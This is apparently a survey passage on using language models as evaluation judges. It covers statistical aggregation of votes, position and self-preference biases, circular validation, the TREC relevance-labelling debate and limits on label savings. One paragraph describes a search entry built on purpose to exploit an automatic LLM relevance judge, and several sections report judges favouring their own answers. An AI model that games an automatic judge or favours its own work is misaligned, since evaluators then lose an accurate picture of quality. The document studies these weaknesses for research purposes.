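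Votes alone are not always enough to distinguish independent evidence from a shared blind spot, although Amazon Science writes that a good method of combining votes "should be able to tell the difference." With three judges, even the simpler version of the model has ten unknowns and only seven independent frequencies, so it could not correct the earlier three-rater example. With four raters, the model can represent both explanations in the table above, but the votes don't determine which is correct. The hidden answer is the yes/no division that best explains the votes under the assumed form of dependence, so a bias that affects all the judges can become part of it.

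### Ambiguous items and order effects

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines human and LLM verdicts on pairs of texts. Its model gives each pair a strength of preference and a separate tendency to end in a tie, so it need not assume that someone made an error when the texts are closely matched. It also estimates how often each person reports A, B or a tie for each underlying verdict. As in the work on toxic comments by Guerdan and colleagues, the method requires a form that lets people declare a tie.

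LLM judges often favour the text they see first or the one they see second. To measure this, the researchers show each pair in both orders. If θ is the preference for text A and β is the judge's preference for the first position, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

$$\ell_{AB}=2\theta+2\beta \qquad \ell_{BA}=2\theta-2\beta$$

For example, log-odds of 3 when A comes first and 1 when it comes second give θ = 1 and β = 0.5. This works without trusted labels because the researchers change the order themselves and know it is unrelated to quality.

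Zhang and colleagues suggest extending the model to other biases, such as a preference for longer answers. But swapping the answers doesn't change their lengths, so the judge would favour the longer one in both orders, and the model would include that preference in θ. Separating length from quality would require changing the answers' lengths.

In a simulation with known biases, the model estimated a position bias of 0.01 for a judge that had none and 1.40 for a judge whose true bias was 2.0. It clearly identified the biased judge but underestimated its bias by 30%.

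The researchers then applied the model to pairs of summaries from SummEval, with labels from the dataset's experts and crowdworkers and verdicts from GPT-4o-mini. They hid one person's test labels at a time and predicted them from the remaining evidence:

| Evidence about the hidden verdict | Accuracy for experts | Accuracy for crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Other people only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
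| Both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

When the model used only human labels, the hidden verdict was close to the crowd's view. Adding one LLM judge moved it towards the experts' view. Because the two groups' ratings are almost unrelated, the hidden verdict depends heavily on who is on the panel. Someone who already trusts the experts may consider the change an improvement, but the votes can't show that it is.

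BayesJudge defines the hidden verdict by assuming in advance that each annotator usually reports it correctly. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that annotators have often passed training or screening. But if the training taught everyone to reward tidy grammar, they would all report the same biased verdict, and the assumption would still appear to hold.

### Defining the shared signal as human preference

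Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, take a different approach and define the hidden quantity as human preference. In their model, called Bridge, the judge's underlying score for a text is

$$Z^{l}=\beta Z^{h}+\gamma^{\top}X$$

where Z<sup>h</sup> is the human preference score, β is a scaling factor (unrelated to the position bias above) and X is a list of features such as length or sentiment. The coefficients γ show how each feature moves the judge away from the human score.

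Unlike the other methods in this section, Bridge needs some human labels. For a yes/no question, it converts the judge's probability of "yes" to log-odds, so 0.9 becomes a score of 2.2. It then fits a regression that predicts the human labels from this score and the features. With six judges and two collections of chatbot answers, the adjusted scores agreed with human ratings better than the original scores did.

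Bridge defines a judge's bias relative to human preferences, so it assumes that the human labels are right. Suppose every extra hundred words raises human preference by 0.3 even when the content is no better, and β is 1. If the judge rewards length equally, the coefficient for length is zero and the shared bias goes undetected. If the judge ignores length, the coefficient is −0.3, and correcting the judge adds the human preference for longer answers to its scores. Polo and colleagues recognise that human bias can cause differences between judge and human, and say that corrections should be relative to human preferences if the aim is to match people. Bridge is useful for that aim, but it cannot show that a judge is more accurate than the labels.

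### Items that remain hard to judge

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, examine whether people and LLM judges find the same items difficult. They used SummEval's eight human raters and 17 small open models, and fitted the same kind of model to each group separately:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}=c+1)}{P(\text{score}=c)}=\theta_i-\rho_r-\delta_d-\tau_c$$

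This *many-facet Rasch model* predicts scores from the summary's quality (θ), the rater's severity (ρ), the strictness of the criterion (δ) and the difficulty of reaching the next point on the scale (τ). Cong and colleagues used these predictions to calculate each summary's *residual hardness* on each criterion, which is the average distance between the actual scores and the predicted ones. If the model predicts a score of 4 from each of three raters and they give 2, 4 and 5, the residual hardness is (2 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 1.

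The two groups' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37, but their estimates of residual hardness correlated at only 0.15, or 0.09 by rank. With only the seven largest LLM judges, the rank correlation for quality was 0.41. Dropping the crowdworkers as well raised it to 0.69, but the rank correlation for residual hardness stayed at 0.09.

People and models also differed in which criterion was harder. On consistency with the article, 75% of the summaries counted as hard for the models and 51% as hard for people. On coherence, 35% counted as hard for the models and 57% as hard for people. Cong and colleagues suggest that checking facts may be harder for the models, while people may apply more varied standards to coherence.

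Another possible explanation is that the model gives each summary a single quality score for all four criteria. Suppose every judge correctly gives a summary 5 for fluency, coherence and relevance but 1 for consistency, because it contains an invented fact. The model would predict a much higher consistency score, so the summary would appear hard even though all the judges agreed. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that residual hardness can reflect poor model fit as well as disagreement between raters.

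The opposite error can occur if every judge misses the invented fact and gives the summary top marks on all four criteria. The scores then fit the model well, and the summary appears easy. Each group's quality scale comes only from that group's own ratings, so a flaw that everyone in the group misses does not lower the summary's estimated quality. Comparing the groups can show that people and models judge a summary differently, but not which of them is right. If both miss the invented fact, the comparison will not reveal it.

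## Circular comparisons and the limits of using a model as ground truth

Evidence for a judge is circular when it depends on the judge's verdicts or on a source that makes the same mistakes. If a school has one language model mark essays and uses a second to check whether the marks are fair, their agreement is weak evidence if both overrate tidy grammar. Shared errors bias the label-free statistical models in the same way, and a human adjudicator who reads a judge's reasons before deciding may adopt its errors. A conclusion based on circular evidence can still be true, but the evidence would look much the same if the conclusion were false.

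### When models decide whether models beat people

*LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks practice answers for the school-leaving exam in New South Wales, Australia. It uses GPT-5 to write marking criteria from official documents, mark the answer and explain the mark. For 37 questions, two other models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B, compared the system's explanation with a human tutor's and chose the better one or recorded a tie. The system won 26 comparisons, tied 11 and lost none. The paper reports a win rate of 80.4%, which averages the two models' separate scores and so doesn't follow from these counts.

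Xu and colleagues sensibly hid the source of each explanation, shuffled the order and chose judges from different model families than GPT-5. But they drew the judging criteria from the state's official marking principles, which are also in the system's prompts, so the judges were partly checking whether an explanation followed instructions the system had been given. A second measure, overlap in wording with the official documents, has the same flaw because the system received those documents as input. The system scored about 100 times higher than the tutor on this measure.

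The tutor was also a weak point of comparison. Xu and colleagues say that the tutor worked under time pressure and made some errors, and at least one comment was not really feedback for a student. It calls a badly misspelled answer incomprehensible and adds, "As an AI, you may be able to decipher this."

The two models assessed how well an explanation supported the mark, not whether the mark was right. One question asked students to "discuss" a trade deficit. The system required arguments for and against, although the official glossary also accepts one side, and gave 1 mark out of 4 to an answer that the tutor gave full marks. Xu and colleagues call the system's interpretation incorrect. An explanation can apply a wrong rule and still win on clarity. GPT-5 with a simpler prompt gave marks closer to the tutor's than the full system did.

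Researchers could test the explanations on students instead of relying on a language model's ratings. Half the students would get the system's explanations, and the other half would get explanations from tutors who had the same documents and enough time. Everyone would then answer a similar question, and examiners who didn't know who had received which explanations would mark the answers. Higher marks for the first group would suggest that the system's explanations were better.

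### When models choose between two human evaluations

Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, used LLMs to try to resolve conflicts between human evaluations. For each of three published human evaluations, two teams had repeated the original as exactly as possible, and one team's results agreed with it while the other's contradicted it. It was unclear which repetition to believe. Huidrom and Belz gave groups of three or four models the instructions the human evaluators had received. The table shows how the models' average scores for each text-generating system correlated with the human scores.

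| What the evaluators rated | Systems | Models with original study | Models with agreeing repetition | Models with contradicting repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of fact-check explanations | 3 | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.87 to 0.98 | −0.66 to 0.01 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 7 | 0.89 to 0.97 | 0.94 to 0.98 | −0.15 to 0.06 |
| Coherence of basketball reports | 5 | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 | −0.63 to −0.55 |
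| Lack of repetition in the same reports | 5 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.90 to 0.94 | −0.62 to −0.48 |
| Grammar of the same reports | 5 | 0.70 to 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.13 to 0.36 |

The models clearly agreed with the original study in every row except perhaps the last. Huidrom and Belz conclude that models can check conflicting human evaluations if the models agree strongly with one another and with only one of the evaluations. They suspect that data-processing mistakes, such as reversed signs, produced some of the contradictory results.

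The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Huidrom and Belz assembled the nine groups that rated meeting summaries from only six models, so any two groups shared at least half their members. When only three systems are compared, unrelated scores would correlate at 0.95 or more by chance about one time in ten. The correlations for meeting summaries also depend heavily on one of the seven "systems", which is a set of human-written summaries. Both the models and the original evaluators rated it far above the others. Without it, the models' correlations with the original study fall to between 0.21 and 0.57.

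The reasoning is also circular, because it treats the models as reliable for agreeing with one human evaluation, then treats that evaluation as correct because the models agree with it. If the models and the original evaluators both favored long summaries, a repeat evaluation by people who ignored length would look like the faulty one.

The published scores provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the models. In the contradicting repetition for meeting summaries, the human-written texts ranked only third of seven, behind two automatic systems. That would be surprising if the evaluators had read carefully and nobody had mixed up the data. Someone could check the raw files for a mix-up, or give new evaluators summaries with known faults, such as one that omits the meeting's main decision.

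### Do models favour their own answers?

Judges often assess the work of other language models, and sometimes their own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) describes *self-preference*, in which a model rates its own texts above others that people consider equally good. It reports that the preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own texts.

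By 2025, researchers disagreed about what such results meant, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate bias from quality by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with the consensus of several other strong models. But this check is also circular, because any taste the models share would count as quality.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by using questions with verifiable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models on maths problems, programming tasks and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. The better a model was at a task, the more often it preferred its own answers, and those preferences were mostly correct. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct,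 Qwen2.5-72B was right in 97% of the cases where it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong. If a judge's own answer is the correct one in 90% of such pairs, it will be right 90% of the time by always choosing its own answer. A high share of justified choices therefore doesn't show that a judge is impartial.

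The 86% doesn't prove favouritism either, because a judge that can't solve a problem may find any plausible wrong answer convincing, whichever model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that favours its own work should choose its own wrong answer more often than the replacement. The table gives the average probability that judges assigned to their own inferior answers, and how much higher this was than the probability for other models' inferior answers.

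| Judge and task | Questions | Chooses its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 50 | 62% | 19 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 58 | 65% | 23 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 145 | 36% | 0 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, maths | 106 | 41% | −2 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 104 | 47% | −23 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. Most of the apparent self-preference was ordinary misjudgement of hard questions, although some of the larger models still clearly favoured their own answers. The control may overcorrect if some replacement answers come from related models whose style the judge also favours. For summaries and other open-ended tasks, language models also decided which text was inferior, so the evidence from maths and MMLU is more reliable.

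The two studies disagree about whether it helps to have judges reason before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and Qwen models even seemed to favour their own answers more.

Hiding who wrote an answer is an easy precaution against self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know the source. Judges scored a choice higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. But the models in that study selected something instead of writing it, so there were no clues from style. In ordinary text, a judge may still recognise or prefer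 a familiar style. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports pronounced self-preference in several leading models that are otherwise good at telling strong answers from weak ones.

### The dispute over search results

Researchers who evaluate search engines have debated circularity in more detail than most. They score a search system by whether it returns documents that assessors have labelled relevant. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has collected such labels since 1991. Labelling for a typical task takes six contractors two to four weeks, so a model that could do it would save a lot of money. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) presents arguments for and against using models this way, and a compromise in which people and models share the work.

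*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) argues that an evaluation can't show a system to be better than the judge whose labels it uses as the answer key. If a new system finds a relevant document that the judge wrongly labeled irrelevant, the evaluation counts this as an error, so a system that is better than the judge must score below one that copies the judge. Soboroff also sees no real difference between judging relevance and searching, since both predict which documents are relevant. If a model were better at this than every search system, we would use it as the search system.

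Human labels used as ground truth also cap the performance a test can measure, as Soboroff acknowledges. A test can show that a model is better than people only if the people it is compared with did not produce those labels.

A better system is less certain to rank below a worse one when neither is a copy of the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that for yes/no questions the ranking reverses completely if the systems are right wherever the judge is right. In the example below, the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions.

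| | Truly correct | Score from the judge if the system is right wherever the judge is | Score from the judge if their errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 85 | 95 | 71 |
| System B | 90 | 90 | 74 |

In the first case, system B loses because it avoids more of the judge's mistakes. In the second, the judge's mistakes lower both scores, but the better system still wins. Dorner and colleagues found a similar contrast on MMLU. A simulated judge that was 60% accurate and made random errors ranked ten leading models almost perfectly, while Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, put them in the wrong order.

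LLM judges and search systems are likely to share errors because many search systems now contain language models. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tests judges made from re-rankers, models that improve the order of a search engine's first results. These judges rated the re-ranker they were made from highest, followed by others in the same family.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, examined 75 entries in a 2024 TREC task that had labels both from people and from UMBRELA, an LLM labelling tool. They ranked the entries by each set of labels and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.89 overall but only 0.51 among the top 20, where the two sets of labels gave opposite orders for 24% of pairs. The top matters most to researchers,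 who usually have to show that a new method beats the best existing ones. One entry came fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by the human ones. Its builders had deliberately ranked its results with LLM relevance judgments to show that a team could exploit an automatic judge.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results. The reordered results scored better on the human labels, so UMBRELA's labels contain information about relevance. But UMBRELA was no longer useful for comparing those systems. Twelve of them scored above 0.95 out of 1 on its labels and only 0.68 to 0.72 on the human ones. Among the top five systems, seven of the ten pairs were in the opposite order under the two sets of labels (tau = −0.40).

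Some of this disagreement would occur without circularity. The top systems differ little, people judged only 27 queries, and reordering every system's results with the same labels makes the systems more alike. Two independent groups of human assessors might also disagree about close pairs, but the study has no such comparison. Clarke and Dietz hold that only people can supply a gold standard for usefulness, so their figures don't test whether the human labels were right.

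Upadhyay and colleagues, who analysed the same TREC task and developed UMBRELA, concluded instead that its labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring a system's overall performance. They also found no clear benefit from having people help the model. Soboroff quotes Paul Thomas and colleagues, who reported that LLM labels for a commercial search engine had "proved more accurate than any third-party labeler, including staff". A third-party labeller is someone other than the person who made the search. Such a comparison can show that a judge is better than other people's labels if the searcher's own verdict is the answer key, because neither the judge nor those people wrote the key.

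Recent work supports a limited version of the defenders' case. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites tau values of 0.8 and higher when LLM labels replace human ones, but also research in which models missed finer distinctions of relevance. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites a large comparison in which rankings agreed well overall but less well on individual topics. In tests on Portuguese documents, LLM labels gave similar rankings on measures that reward putting relevant documents near the top of the list, but not on a measure that counts the relevant documents among the first ten. LLM labels therefore seem adequate for separating strong systems from weak ones, but there is much less reason to trust them to choose between the best systems.

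Soboroff allows one exception, for a judge that has information that the systems it evaluates lack. If developers train the judge on human labels for the test queries, and the search systems do not have access to those labels, the judge can recognise relevant documents that the systems miss.

### Correcting many judge labels with a few trusted ones

A researcher can combine a judge with people by having the judge label everything and using a few trusted human labels to correct its average. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 chatbot answers. Experts check another 200 answers, chosen at random, and pass 70% of them, while the judge passes 78% of the same 200. The judge is too lenient by 8 points, so the corrected pass rate is 80 − 8 = 72%.

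Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*. Dorner and colleagues write the estimator as

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{N+n}\tilde s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

s is the trusted score for an answer (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), and s̃ is the judge's score. The first sum covers the N answers that only the judge has scored, and the second covers the n answers that have both scores. The estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is, as long as the n answers are a random sample.

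The correction also adds random error, because it comes from only 200 answers. If the judge and the experts often disagree in both directions, the corrected figure can be less precise than the experts' 70% alone. Researchers therefore take a weighted average of the two:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\lambda\hat\theta+(1-\lambda)\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j$$

With the best weight λ and an unlimited number of judge labels, n trusted labels are worth

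$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

trusted labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the trusted ones. If ρ is 0.6, the 200 expert labels are worth about 310. If it is 0.9, they are worth about 1,050. Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass/fail scores, no other unbiased method can do better with the same randomly chosen data.

A judge can agree with the experts often and still save no labels. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and the judge passes a random 95% of its answers, the judge agrees with perfect labels 90.5% of the time. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong, so ρ is zero.

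Like the Bridge model in the previous section, this correction treats the trusted labels as right, so it adds any bias in them to the result.

### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues applies to a judge that agrees with the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so researchers still need at least half the trusted labels they would need without the judge, however many answers it scores.

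For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A judge no more accurate than the model gives at least 10 wrong verdicts. The most useful such judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 right ones. The 80 answers it passes are all correct. Half of the 20 it rejects are right, so we can't tell from its verdict whether a rejected answer is right or wrong.

The variance that remains is 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge. The judge therefore makes each trusted label worth 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 labels. If the model's error rate is e, the same calculation gives

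$$\frac{e(1-e)}{2e\times\tfrac14}=2(1-e)$$

This gets closer to 2 as the model improves but never reaches it. A judge that made its 10 mistakes by passing all the wrong answers would be useless, because it would pass everything. The full proof covers every combination of the two kinds of mistake.

In experiments, the savings in trusted labels were often smaller. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, a trusted label combined with the judge's scores was worth more than two trusted labels alone only when the strongest judges assessed Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers on MT-Bench, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the factor stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest. Dorner and colleagues also cite earlier studies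 in which using trusted labels to correct a judge's scores rarely made those labels worth more than 1.5 times their number.

The researchers tried two ways around the limit. First, they used a judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts. This helped, but the savings factor was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also calculated the factor separately for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, in case a judge that was weaker overall was stronger in some of them. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was below two in every subject.

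A judge that is more accurate than the model can save more labels. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is at most 1, each trusted label is worth at most 2/ε labels used without the judge. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could therefore save up to three-quarters of the labels. In the example with 100 questions, a judge that caught all 10 wrong answers and rejected only 5 right ones would make half as many mistakes as the model, but each trusted label would be worth 2.7 labels, below the limit of 4.

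A developer whose new model is better than all existing ones may have no stronger judge to use. But judging an answer can be easier than producing it, for instance when the judge has a correct solution to compare it with, and in that case the limit of two need not apply.

The theorem applies to any cheap source of labels, including people. If a majority vote of crowdworkers is less accurate than the model they are rating, even unlimited votes can at most double the effective number of expert labels.
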